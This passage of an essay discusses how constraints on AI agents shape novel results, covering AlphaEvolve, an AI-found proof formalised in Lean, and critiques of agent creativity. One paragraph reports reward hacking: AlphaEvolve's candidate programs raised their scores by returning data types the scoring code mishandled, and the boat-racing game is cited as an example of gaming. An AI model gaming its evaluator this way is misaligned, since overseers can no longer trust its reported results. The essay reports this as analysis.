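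Users still have to choose whether the model writes code that constructs an answer directly or code that searches for one. The best choice depends on the problem, which fits the view that the right constraint varies with the task. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetrical answers, which a short program can describe, and that search suits irregular ones. For some matrix sizes, they also got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

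Adding requirements sometimes widened the search. Scoring programs on several measures often improved results even on the one measure the researchers cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to work in different ways, so the model sees more varied examples.

A constraint can also make unusual solutions safe to use. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The existing software first lists the machines with enough room for a job, and AlphaEvolve's formula only ranks the machines on that list, so even an odd formula can't send a job to a machine that is too full. Google adopted the formula across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

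### Constraining the result and constraining the route

These systems set strict limits on the result, such as a correct product with fewer multiplications, but looser limits on the steps, methods and parts that the agent may use to get there. Novikov and colleagues likewise describe a person defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve working out "How?".

That description leaves out how much of the search AlphaEvolve's software controls. The software chooses which program to improve, when to call the model and when to run the evaluator. The model can't skip a test, run its own experiment or choose to return to an earlier idea. By Franceschelli and Musolesi's definition, this is closer to a workflow than to an agent. A fixed workflow therefore doesn't rule out historically new results.

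The fixed loop still allowed those results because the model can write nearly any program in the marked blocks, whatever the order of the steps. Restricting it to changing the loss function, by contrast, rules out every solution that needs a different optimiser. Audran-Reiss's instruction to propose similar ideas also steers the agent away from whole families of methods. A builder who prescribes an agent's steps or limits its edits should therefore ask which solutions this rules out. In the login repair, an agent told to run the tests after every change can still reach any solution, but one told to edit only the password check cannot make a repair elsewhere in the code.

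Some structure in an agent's process may even increase novelty. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) describes an agent that develops research proposals over several rounds by editing a map of concepts from earlier papers with four set operations. Its proposals used more novel methods than those of a model that answered a single prompt or those of The AI Scientist, a system that carries out whole research projects. On GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's ideas were the least original in the comparison but among the most feasible. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constraints, because the operations gave the agent new abilities as well as a procedure. The agent's proposals were also not significantly more novel than those of another agent built for producing ideas.

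Agents can game limits on the result, as in the boat-racing game. AlphaEvolve cannot alter its evaluator, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's candidate programs sometimes raised their scores without solving anything, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring code mishandled. The need for automatic scoring also rules out questions that only manual experiments can answer.

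### A proof found first and formalised afterwards

Mathematics has an unusually strict standard for results, because a proof must be correct at every step, but mathematicians may search for a proof in any way they like. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture implies that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less focused than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

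OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and that it was in Lean the next day. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews, the key to the argument was a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

The model thus had the idea before it had to use the strict format, much as in the experiments where models wrote a free draft before filling in a schema. Lean accepts no gaps, so a model writing in it from the start would presumably have had to complete each step before learning whether the overall plan worked. Testing whether the order mattered would require a second run in which the same model worked in Lean throughout.

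OpenAI's earlier *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, with no surrounding software to guide it through a search of proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the argument afterwards. The model solved a prominent open problem without the kind of fixed loop of proposals and tests that AlphaEvolve's 2025 discoveries relied on. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model again produced the arguments, and staff helped to write them up and formalize them in Lean.

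*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines a release in which OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model, a rough success rate of 9 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. As in the invented login example, a low success rate matters little when a reliable check can pick out what works. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement matches the original problem.

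In these proofs, agents turned novelty into results, which Bhushan and colleagues did not find in their competitions. Newer models probably explain much of the difference, but the competitions also left little room for new methods to raise scores. Audran-Reiss and colleagues note that in about half of the 22 competitions they used for their experiment, less than 3 per cent separated the bronze-medal threshold from the best score. Where thousands of people have already tuned the standard methods, a new one has to be very well made to beat them. An unsolved conjecture leaves more room for a new method because the standard ones have already failed.

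### Agents in spaces that people design

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that this kind of freedom is limited because agents explore spaces that people have laid out for them. Developers choose the tools, and those tools reflect how people already think about a field. Some agents can make new tools, but they still use a model of human language to write them. They argue that such an agent can only complete what its developer began, "filling a gap in the space rather than transforming it".

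AlphaEvolve fits the description well, since people chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and marked the code that the model could change. Its 48-multiplication method belongs to a family of solutions that mathematicians have studied since Strassen. But a space that people designed can still contain solutions that nobody foresaw, just as people designed the rules of chess without knowing which games would be worth playing.

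The claim about human language is weaker because it doesn't account for selection. Suppose an improved program needs 15 helpful changes, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of proposing each one. Its chance of proposing all 15 in a row is about 1 in 33 billion billion. If an evaluator detects each improvement and the software keeps it, the model needs about 20 attempts per change, or 300 in total. The system can then reach programs that the model alone would almost never write, as long as each change raises the score.

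AlphaEvolve also built some of its own tools. For many of the mathematical problems, the model wrote search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a poor starting point, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. All of these programs came from the same language model, as Franceschelli and Musolesi would point out, but the evaluator selected them by how well they worked, not by how closely they resembled human code.

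The local smoothing proof is a harder test of their argument but doesn't refute it. They accept that models can prove new theorems from established premises, but deny that models can invent the premises, as the founders of non-Euclidean geometry did. By that standard, a proof of a 1991 conjecture counts as exploration even if it needed a new equation, unless the equation turns out to change how mathematicians think about the field. But if exploration includes results like this one, confining models to a human space suppresses much less useful novelty than the word "gap" implies.

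Their argument is more persuasive about the choice of problem. They quote Einstein and Infeld's remark that formulating a problem often matters more than solving it, and in all these cases people formulated the problems. Sogge posed the conjecture, and AlphaEvolve's users decided what to measure. The experiments on product ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* also support this. Ideas were more varied when a person picked the problem and the AI solved it (0.74, on a scale where higher means more varied) than when an agent refined its own ideas (0.58). People working without AI produced the most varied ideas of all.
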